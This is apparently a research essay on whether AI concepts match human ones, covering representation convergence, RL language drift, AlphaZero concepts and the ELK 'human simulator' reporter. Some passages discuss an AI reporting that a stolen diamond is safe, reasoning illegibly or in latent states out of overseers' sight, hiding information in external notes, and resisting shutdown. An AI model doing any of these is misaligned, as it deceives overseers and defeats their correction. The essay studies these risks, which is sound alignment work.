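Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. First, a larger network usually represents each input as a longer list of numbers, which gives unrelated data more chances to correlate. This inflates measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between all pairs of inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 24 layers and the other has 32, that makes 768 comparisons, and the best of them may be high by luck.

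To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They then found the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

In the toy case, a threshold of 0.7 would turn the score of 0.83 into about 0.44.

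The correction removed most of the evidence that networks converge on the same overall arrangement. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The corresponding correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports this hypothesis. The models agreed less, and larger models lost more of their advantage, as the criterion for a match required closer agreement in the similarity values.

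*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours. When there are only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model given a picture of a car can find another car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. With ten neighbours, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the number of items rose from 1,024 to 15 million.

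The lower score is still far above chance, and agreement between the models persisted when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words. Recent language models did not follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had found, at least when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by reasoning tests.

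This is a much bigger problem for the claim that the kind of data doesn't matter than for the claim that similar systems learn similar things. In the same large collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from different families also matched closely on which captions within a category were most alike, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. If developers keep building advanced AI from language models, these figures may be the most relevant to the typical-case standard.

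### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange their representations in nearly the same way, we should be able to translate between them without examples of matching items. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for networks that turn a passage of text into a vector. They used a million vectors from each network, with no passage shared between the two sets.

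Their translator is trained to produce vectors that a second network, itself trained to spot translations, can't distinguish from real ones. It is also trained so that a vector translated there and back returns to where it started, and so that passages that were similar before translation stay similar. This is much like de Blanc's method of choosing $\phi$ and a return map by structure alone, except that nobody has to write down either ontology.

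The test was to pick out the right passage from 8,192 candidates using its translated vector. On text of the kind used in training, the translator succeeded 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Comparing the vectors without translation almost never worked for networks built on different base models.

The results were less consistent on data further from the training data. On medical records, translations between networks with different base models succeeded 1% to 60% of the time, depending on the pair. For one pair, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones (1 means the same direction), but the correct record was the closest match only 1% of the time. Translations to and from CLIP, a network trained on both images and text, succeeded 0% to 72% of the time.

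So structure alone can sometimes supply a translation. But both networks in each pair were trained largely on human text, and the method needed enough ordinary data to learn from. Neither condition holds for an AI concept that nobody has named and that matters only in rare situations.

A whole vector also mixes many concepts, so matching individual features would be more useful for ontology identification. Huh and colleagues mention "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same visual pattern in many different vision models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) covers feature matching in language models. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers can then look for features in two models that respond to the same text. A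 good match is evidence of a shared concept, but it doesn't show how much of each model has no match.

### Do networks group things the way people do?

Psychologists often study human concepts by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. We can give a network the same test by finding the two pictures it represents most similarly and counting the third as its answer. Random guessing would match the human answer a third of the time.

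*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that making image classifiers larger improved their accuracy but did not consistently bring them closer to human judgements. More varied training data helped, as did training on images together with text. Human concepts for food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but the match was weak for sports equipment and for objects associated with royalty.

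In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from 473 people for three kinds of comparison, then trained several networks to match human judgements better. They also measured how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Comparison | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
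| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the edge of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before this training, the worst network did hardly better than chance on broad categories. One common classifier put lizards close to some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it put them with other animals. (The trained networks could beat the human figure because they learned to predict the majority, and individual people often disagree with the majority.)

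Muttenthaler and colleagues stretched, rotated and shifted one network's representations until its choices matched an existing set of human judgements as closely as possible. They used this "teacher" to generate answers for a very large number of new triplets, then trained the other networks on those answers. The training usually made these networks better at ordinary tasks too. When they had only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. ARC demands that a solution remain competitive, and here a more human-like ontology did not generally reduce performance.

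The teacher is also good evidence that a network can match human judgements poorly and still have the relevant concepts. After a simple linear change to existing representations, it agreed with people 61.7% of the time on the original judgements, where the highest achievable figure was about 66.7%. Most of the information was already in those representations, but arranged differently. However, the teacher had learned from pictures paired with human descriptions, and the judgements concerned everyday objects. A network with less exposure to human language might not do so well.

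Familiar labels for a network's concepts can also mislead. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) looked for the properties that networks use to judge similarity. Many seemed easy to interpret, but the networks relied more on appearance and people relied more on meaning. Even the properties that looked human only approximated the human ones and were less consistent.

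### Do better networks see less like us?

Neuroscientists compare networks with brains by recording how neurons respond to a set of pictures and fitting each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations. If the network is a good model of the brain, this weighted sum should also predict the neuron's response to new pictures.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examines how these predictions changed as vision models improved. For neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that monkeys use to recognise objects, the predictions improved until the models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. At that point the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate models explained less. A 2023 vision model that recognised objects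 better than people do was no better at predicting the neurons' responses than a small model from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also ran a game in which people marked the parts of a picture they thought were important for recognising an object. They compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest network accounted for about half of the variation in the human marks. Agreement dropped sharply among more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds and textures, and sometimes on labels in the picture.

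*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain recordings and reached the opposite conclusion, that better models generally matched the brain better, though the correlation was only moderate for vision.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), very different vision models get nearly the same brain score, and the best can predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain can. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) adds that a good overall prediction can hide aspects of the brain's response that the model doesn't capture. I would not treat brain scores as strong evidence for either side.

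 The game is more informative about concepts, because it concerns the features that a network actually uses to decide.

Linsley and colleagues also reversed some of the drift by training networks to rely on the parts of the picture that people had marked. The networks' decisions became more human-like, and their fit to the neurons improved. High accuracy therefore doesn't inevitably cause the divergence, but more data from the internet didn't remove it, and reducing it took data that people had produced for the purpose.

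### Concepts without a human name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, $H$ and $M$, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even where the sets appear to overlap. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a unit a new name, to remind people that it may not match the human idea of sentiment.

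"We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" proposes inventing words to teach machine concepts to people and human concepts to machines. Its experiments added new words to a language model's vocabulary, including one for the human concept of variety in answers and one for the model's own concept of a good answer. People can learn at least some machine concepts, since strong chess players have learned ideas taken from AlphaZero.

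The paper assumes that the two sets differ and does not measure whether they do. For ELK, a concept in $M$ but not in $H$ does no harm by itself. The vault's AI may use an idea about transistors that nobody understands, and a reporter can still answer that the diamond is gone, as long as the AI's other variables determine this. A human concept with no counterpart in $M$ is a more serious problem, because the reporter then has nothing to translate.

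### From convergence to optimism

An optimist might argue that ontology mismatch should be rare in the systems people build, because networks already share many concepts with one another and with humans, and this overlap has grown as networks have improved. This inference could fail at several points.

Most of these networks learned from similar collections of photographs and text, and developers built them in similar ways, which may explain why they agree. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want systems that reason like people, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. If these similarities explain the agreement, a network that learned from different data might not share it. Even the agreement between images and text is weaker evidence than it seems, because people choose what to photograph and how to describe it.

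A typical-case claim covers only one training process, so it doesn't matter whether networks agree because of the structure of reality or because of shared data, provided that the next system has the same cause. The cause matters a great deal when developers change the process. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that do well at many tasks, and expect that a specialised system might use shortcuts with little connection to reality. A predictor trained to run one building could be such a system.

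Average scores can also hide disagreements about individual items. In a test with 1,024 items, two networks could disagree completely about the neighbours of one item, possibly the stolen diamond, and the score would fall by only about 0.001. This is a practical concern, because translations of the medical records can be close to correct on average and still almost never identify the right record.

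*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a deeper version of this difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature of a network is active whenever the network sees a diamond or a perfect fake. The feature might represent diamonds, or it might represent things that are either diamonds or perfect fakes. Similarity measures can't determine which, because they only measure which things vary together. Two networks might agree on every ordinary photograph even if one tracks diamonds and the other tracks the appearance of diamonds.

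An optimist can reply that researchers don't have to rely on averages, because they can test the concepts they care about and include fakes in the test, much as the experiments with quirky models did. Networks may also represent different distances between items without lacking any information, as Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher model showed. Huh and colleagues similarly defend their metric by arguing that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. This reply seems right for fakes that people can recognise, but researchers have no correct labels for the ones people can't.

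Finally, the trend may not continue once AI is better than people. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that networks will converge on reality, which human concepts only approximate. Some concepts people rely on today may turn out, like ghosts in Wentworth's example, to correspond to little or nothing in reality. Networks could then agree with one another more and more while agreeing with people less. Linsley and colleagues' results on vision fit this pattern, but they come from a narrow task and don't show that it holds in general.

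Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what such systems do. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a system can outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster and with fewer mistakes, as a pocket calculator does. Their examples, AlphaFold and AlphaGo, suggest that new concepts are possible, but not that familiar ones must disappear.

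There is also reason to expect human concepts to survive, because an AI that learns from human text or works with people has to predict what they will say and do, and their concepts help with this. By the argument from many tasks, that should keep those concepts in the model. But the AI could keep them only as facts about people. It might represent very well what a guard means by "the diamond is safe" and when the guard will believe it, but use other variables for its own predictions about the diamond. This network would score highly in a comparison with human judgements, and a reporter trained on it could still become a human simulator.

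## Does reinforcement learning pull an AI's concepts away from ours?

Developers now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards results rather than agreement with human text. Most of the networks in the comparisons above learned from photographs and text that people produced. If RL replaces the concepts a network learned from that data, those comparisons are a poor guide to the systems developers release.

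To see how this might happen, suppose a network begins to use the word "safe" for any diamond that looks safe on camera. In pretraining this habit is costly. The network has to predict text by people who distinguish the two, and it loses accuracy wherever they do. In RL, the network receives a question $x$, writes out some reasoning $z$ and gives an answer $y$. If only the answer counts, training maximises

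$$\pi(y^* \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $\pi$ stands for the network's probabilities. The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so strange reasoning is worth exactly as much as ordinary reasoning if it leads to the right answer equally often. The network also generates its own attempts, so human usage enters the data only if developers put it there. If it sets its own problems too, as a game-playing network does by playing against itself, even the questions no longer come from people.

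### Does RL only select from what is already there?

On a rival view, RL builds very little. It makes a pretrained network's better attempts more frequent, and the concepts stay as they were.

Some simple mathematics makes this view precise. RL methods often penalise a network for moving away from the pretrained model $\pi_0$. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight $\beta$, and $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer, the best possible result of training is

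$$\pi(z, y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(z, y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

RL therefore doesn't change the relative odds of two attempts that earn the same reward. Suppose 9% of the pretrained model's attempts solve a problem in readable steps and 1% solve it in garbled steps. RL makes both kinds of solution more common, but nine out of ten correct solutions are still readable.

On a harder problem, the model might find a readable solution once in 100,000 attempts and stumble on a garbled one once in 10,000. Ten out of eleven correct solutions are now garbled, and RL makes this the model's normal way of writing. Pure selection can therefore spoil readability without creating anything new. (Real training sees only a sample of attempts, so luck also affects which habits it reinforces.)

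*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL only drew out reasoning patterns that the pretrained model already had, while Liu and colleagues (2025) found new behaviour when the tasks were new to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) argue that RL tends to find solutions whose outputs stay close to the original model's. This is somewhat reassuring, but that closeness is also an average, so the outputs could still differ much more in rare cases.

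*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on how difficult the task is. It follows small chess-playing networks from pretraining through RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of good moves that the network already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often brought out correct moves that had been absent before RL, but it also reinforced more wrong moves.

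### What did AlphaZero learn without people?

AlphaZero is a cleaner test of what reward alone produces, because it was trained without any human games. Its network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead, and training adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices and the results of games it plays against itself.

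In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with experts' knowledge of the game written into it, and the researchers coded 116 more themselves. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games to predict the concept's value from the network's activations. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in training.

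In a longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that, from the tenth layer onwards, the probes could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Probes on the bare board or on an untrained network did much worse, so training had made the information easier to read. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

Some concepts then became harder to find. The match between Stockfish's measure of threats and AlphaZero's activations improved for a while, then weakened as AlphaZero grew stronger. In well-trained networks, the probes could often read threats and material (the value of the pieces on the board) in early layers but not in later ones. The network may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the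 Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in another strong chess network, from up to 85% accuracy in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. That network probably learned from another program's evaluations instead of by RL, so RL may not be the cause.

McGrath and colleagues found a pattern in the probes' mistakes when they examined the positions where a probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all twelve where the probe was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score ignores such captures because its search handles them, while AlphaZero's network had learned to look slightly ahead. People could recognise this difference once they examined the positions.

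Chess is a favourable case for finding human concepts, though. Its rules already define the pieces, the squares and checkmate, and human players have spent centuries trying to win the same game. All the test positions came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to apply. The probes also detect only correlation. If something else in the network varies along with king safety in these positions, a probe for king safety will succeed even if the network doesn't represent king safety itself.

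### Can people learn the concepts they lack?

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. They looked for directions along which the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected scored higher at each step than the lines it rejected. They also required each direction to involve as few activations as possible.

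They then applied two filters. A concept had to be *teachable*, so they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A concept also had to be *novel*, meaning that they could reconstruct it better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from its activations on human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

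Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero brought the bishop to the same square but first used it to provoke a pawn move by Black. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later, although provoking it seems to achieve very little at the time. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Strong players know all of these ideas, but the grandmasters found the way AlphaZero combined them unnatural.

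It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from learning these concepts. The sample was tiny, nobody tried the later puzzles without the teaching, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may just have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. The filters also favoured concepts that another learner could pick up from a few examples. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar already or useful in only one position, so they weren't necessarily alien. People can therefore probably learn some machine concepts, but the experiment didn't measure what share of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn.

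### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language models are first trained on human text, and RL could then pull them away from it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, suspected that human examples of reasoning would keep a model from finding better ways to think that people don't use. So they applied RL directly to a pretrained model. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but not for how it reasoned.

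The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam. It wrote longer solutions, checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Guo and colleagues then built a more readable model, R1. They first trained it on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human style, then put it through several more rounds of training. They also rewarded it for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance, according to the DeepSeek report as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

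| Test (% correct) | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After more RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American mathematics exam | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The readable model did better on two of these tests and worse on the other two. Its training differed in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of readability on performance, but it gives no sign that strong reasoning has to be unreadable.

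R1-Zero isn't good evidence of alien concepts either. Its base model learned mainly from English and Chinese, and bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning and that RL unlocks it, which is close to the selection view.

### Odd words in written reasoning

Later models use stranger language. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the idiom that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. The evaluation group METR uncovered reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions", which no reader could connect to the task. Such fragments may still help a model with its task. When Jose (2025) removed illegible passages from the reasoning of several models, the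 models' performance fell considerably.

Sullivan and Koller wanted to know whether RL alone could cause this. They define a model's *language drift* as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(z, y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P_H$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce. They prove that RL on answers alone sets no limit on drift, because the reasoning can move as far as it likes while the reward stays the same. Training on written examples does set a finite limit, since the model has to keep predicting the examples.

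They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they infer that developers may have to accept less and less readable reasoning as models advance. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts getting better at a task as drift. Suppose people solve a problem 1% of the time and a model solves it 99% of the time. When the model succeeds, it writes exactly as people do when they succeed, and when it fails, it writes exactly as they do when they fail. Its drift is about 4.5. If it succeeds 99.99% of the time, its drift is about 9.1, and this grows without limit as the model approaches perfection, even though a person might have written every line.

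Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They reply that if a model correctly answers problems people usually get wrong, but still gives the usual human reasoning, it must have changed what that reasoning means. That is true, but a model can instead learn to produce the correct reasoning that people rarely produce.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small pretrained models on school mathematics problems, using either RL or written solutions, with five runs per method for each model. Other small language models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. The legibility gap in the table is the area between the two training methods' curves, and a negative number means the RL-trained models' reasoning was harder to follow.

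| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after RL | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after written solutions | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Gap when the readers had the same kind of training | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

(The top row counts a correct answer even if the model carried on and invented further questions. Learning to stop accounted for about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under RL.)

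RL made reasoning harder to follow in the two models for which the task was new, and the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Copies of the same model trained in separate RL runs also had trouble following one another's reasoning, so they seem to have drifted in different directions. Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, showed almost no drift. This fits the worked example about garbled solutions. But Qwen is only one model, and it differs from the other two in many ways besides its familiarity with the task. All three models are tiny by current standards, and their reasoning never became as strange as GPT-5's.

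### Has the word changed or the concept?

A model's wording can change while its concepts stay the same. "Owner-gated," for example, is an odd expression for a familiar idea. A model's concepts can also change while its wording stays the same. It could keep writing "the diamond is safe" when it means only that the diamond looks safe.

A legibility test would catch the odd expression but miss the change of concept. Sullivan and Koller describe an intermediate case, in which a model wrote about the cost of a dog when it meant the cost of grooming the dog. The phrase had changed its reference, which is more serious than a change of style. The model may still have distinguished dogs from grooming in its activations, but nobody could tell that from the text.

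*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) comes closer by comparing the name a vision model gives an object in a picture with the box it draws around it. The model had to produce both, but RL rewarded only the box. After 500 steps, the share of correct boxes had risen by 1.4 percentage points. Among the correct boxes, the share with the wrong name had risen from 6.5% to 7.9%. Of 10,000 examples, 229 gained this mismatch and 132 lost it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This happened even though the model had first been trained on supervised examples of reasoning.

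This is direct evidence that rewarding an outcome can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists such divergence between internal computation and written reasoning as a side effect of RL. But the box shows that the model located the object, so the wrong name may only mean that the model described it badly.

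To detect a change in a concept, researchers need the model's activations, as well as labels that don't depend on the model's words. McGrath and colleagues had both, but AlphaZero started with no human concepts to drift from. For a language model, researchers could train a probe for "the diamond is in the room" before RL and test it again afterwards, alongside a new probe trained on the later model. If only the new probe worked, the information would still be there in a different form. If neither worked, the model might have lost the concept or encoded it in a way linear probes can't read. The test would have to include convincing fakes. Comparison with a copy of the model given the same amount of supervised training instead of RL would show whether RL was responsible. None of the language-model studies above ran this test.

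### Reasoning without words

Some developers want models to reason entirely without words. Each word that a language model writes conveys only a little of what its activations contain. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 15 bits for a word or word fragment and 40,000 bits for the internal state behind it. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that let models reason, remember or communicate using such states. It describes these states as more efficient and expressive than text, but also as "machine-native" and not directly readable by humans.

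Du and colleagues tested this with two language models that worked together on simulated household tasks, one making a plan and the other acting on it. The pair completed 70.5% of the familiar kinds of task when the planner sent its internal states, compared with 64.3% when it sent the plan as text. In mathematics, the method scored 36.9%, below the 38.4% of a model trained on written reasoning, and was slightly ahead only on the hardest problems. So sending internal states instead of text has a real but still modest advantage.

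People can't read these internal states, but the states needn't contain unfamiliar concepts. They came from a model writing an ordinary plan, and training encouraged the other model to respond to them much as it would have to the plan's text. A Llama model also learned to use states from a Qwen model, and did as well with them as with states from its own family. This suggests that different models' states have a good deal in common.

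Applying RL to such states with no text to anchor them would be riskier. A model that reasons in words has to put its thoughts into human vocabulary, even if it comes to use that vocabulary oddly. If the model didn't use words, people couldn't look for drift in its wording and would have to rely entirely on probes and other methods that read activations.

### Can people follow the proofs that AI finds?

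The mathematics of 2026 offers a different test, because we can check whether people understand what highly capable systems discover. Sullivan and Koller attribute leading models' recent gains, including their solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, mainly to RL. If RL had pulled these systems far from human concepts, we might expect their proofs to be correct but incomprehensible.

So far experts have coped well with mathematical results produced by AI. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI research system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, November 2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through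 the proof and understood it. An OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof is stronger evidence of understanding than checking it, because people have to see which ideas matter and which they can do without.

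Aaronson and Fortnow also report that a computer has checked versions of both proofs. These checks establish that the proofs are correct but not that anyone understands them, so the experts' work is the relevant evidence.

However, there is a strong selection effect. A proof has to start from definitions that people chose and proceed by steps that others can verify. A system that discovered a theorem through some alien intuition would still have to translate it into this form. The finished proof therefore reveals little about the concepts the system used in its search. Failed translations are also less visible, because an insight that a system can't prove doesn't become a famous result.

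The proofs are good evidence that advanced systems can express new discoveries in human terms when the task requires it. The SmartVault AI's task doesn't require it, because the AI is rewarded for footage that looks right, whether or not anyone can follow its plan. People could also ask the AI to explain the plan, but they have nothing like a proof checker to verify the claim that the diamond is still there.

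## Would a mismatch show up early enough to correct?

Developers who accept the typical-case standard don't have to know in advance what every future system will learn. If an AI's concepts move away from human ones slowly, and people notice, those people can repair the translation between the two as they go. Researchers who hope for this often say that change will be "gradual", but the word covers three different claims.

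### Three meanings of "gradual"

Capability rises gradually if a little more training makes a system only a little better at its tasks. Concepts change gradually if a translation that works for today's model still nearly works for the next one. The change is visible if some measurement that people actually make begins to change when the translation begins to fail.

A learner's method can change without changing its test results. For example, a pupil who switches from memorised times tables to long multiplication may get the same marks before and after. Concepts can also shift smoothly without affecting any test, as a small example shows.

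Suppose the SmartVault's reporter decides whether the diamond is there by combining two numbers. The number $t$ is 1 if the predictor's own variables imply that the diamond is there, and 0 if they imply that it isn't. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how safe the diamond would look to a person. The reporter answers "yes" when

$$(1-w)\,t + w\,a > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $w = 0$ the reporter is a direct translator, and with $w = 1$ it is a human simulator. When people can check the answer, appearances are accurate, so $a = t$ and the reporter is right whatever $w$ is. In a hidden theft, $t = 0$ but $a$ is high. Suppose hidden thefts vary in how convincing they are, with $a$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The reporter then misses every theft for which $a > 1/(2w)$.

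| Weight on appearances, $w$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on checkable questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right on hidden thefts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 25% | 0% |

Now suppose that appearances take slightly less computation, so each round of training raises $w$ a little. The predictor can improve steadily and $w$ never jumps, but people see a perfect record throughout. Nothing in the labelled data pushes $w$ back down. The errors also start late and then increase quickly.

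Someone who could measure $w$ inside the reporter would have a warning long before the first wrong answer. So in this example, whether people have time to correct the mismatch depends on whether they can inspect the reporter's internals and know which quantity to watch.

### The case for correcting mistakes along the way

Christiano defended a gradual view in December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour was worried about *phase shifts*, in which a system starts to represent knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way. He thought such shifts would break interpretability methods, most likely when a system moved from the laboratory to the real world.

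Christiano replied that networks constantly change how they represent information. If such changes are common, researchers can study many of them in systems that aren't yet dangerous. Anyone who thinks only one change matters needs to explain why it would arrive at about the same time as the ability to cause a catastrophe.

Christiano made the same point about safety methods. If a method depends on understanding a network's internals, researchers can find out now whether they understand the internals of today's networks. If it depends on an AI being unable to tell tests from real use, they can test that too. He recommended methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic.

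Alfour offered a scenario in which people with AI assistants can judge plans that reach one day ahead. The planning AI then learns to plan years ahead, and the people approve a plan they can't judge. Christiano thought the scenario skipped the important step of how the planner learned to do this. He argued that whatever improved the planner should also improve the assistants, especially if both are parts of one network and learn from the same data.

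This is a good reply to the worry that assistants will lack the planner's knowledge, but it doesn't ensure that assistants will use that knowledge, which was the difficulty with the human simulator. Christiano acknowledged this and said his own research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervising AI doesn't use in its answers.

Alfour's more troubling point was that an AI in real use might store information in notes or on the internet, where tools that read its activations would miss it. The two agreed that even pencil and paper allows a network kinds of thinking qualitatively different from anything inside it. In principle, such a system could deliberately disempower people without representing that fact internally. A reporter attached to the network would then have nothing to translate, although people could still try to read the notes.

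Shah and Yudkowsky had disagreed about something similar a year earlier. Yudkowsky observed that people can safely train an AI only on tasks where it is too weak to do damage or to fool the people labelling its behaviour. The tasks that matter most differ from these in features that are the same in every safe example. Shah saw no strong reason to expect good behaviour either to carry over to those tasks or to fail on them, just as a robot trained to drive blue cars would not necessarily be bad at driving red ones.

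Shah's answer seems right for many concepts, because most differences between easy and hard cases are irrelevant. But for a reporter, one difference is relevant by construction, because the safe examples never include a hidden theft.

Yudkowsky also doubted that an early warning would be enough, because developers might recognise a warning sign and know how to make it disappear without knowing how to fix its cause.

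### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument for an abrupt change is Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point begin to work far outside the situations it was trained for, but that its good behaviour would not carry over. He called this a *sharp left turn*. Such a turn doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without understanding their own brains.

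Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so almost any training pulls a system towards competence. He compared this to a well that systems slide into. But competence is compatible with many different goals, and nothing comparable pulls a system's goal towards what people want. Competence also gives a system reasons to resist being switched off, whatever its goal, and these reasons work against any habits of obedience it learned in training.

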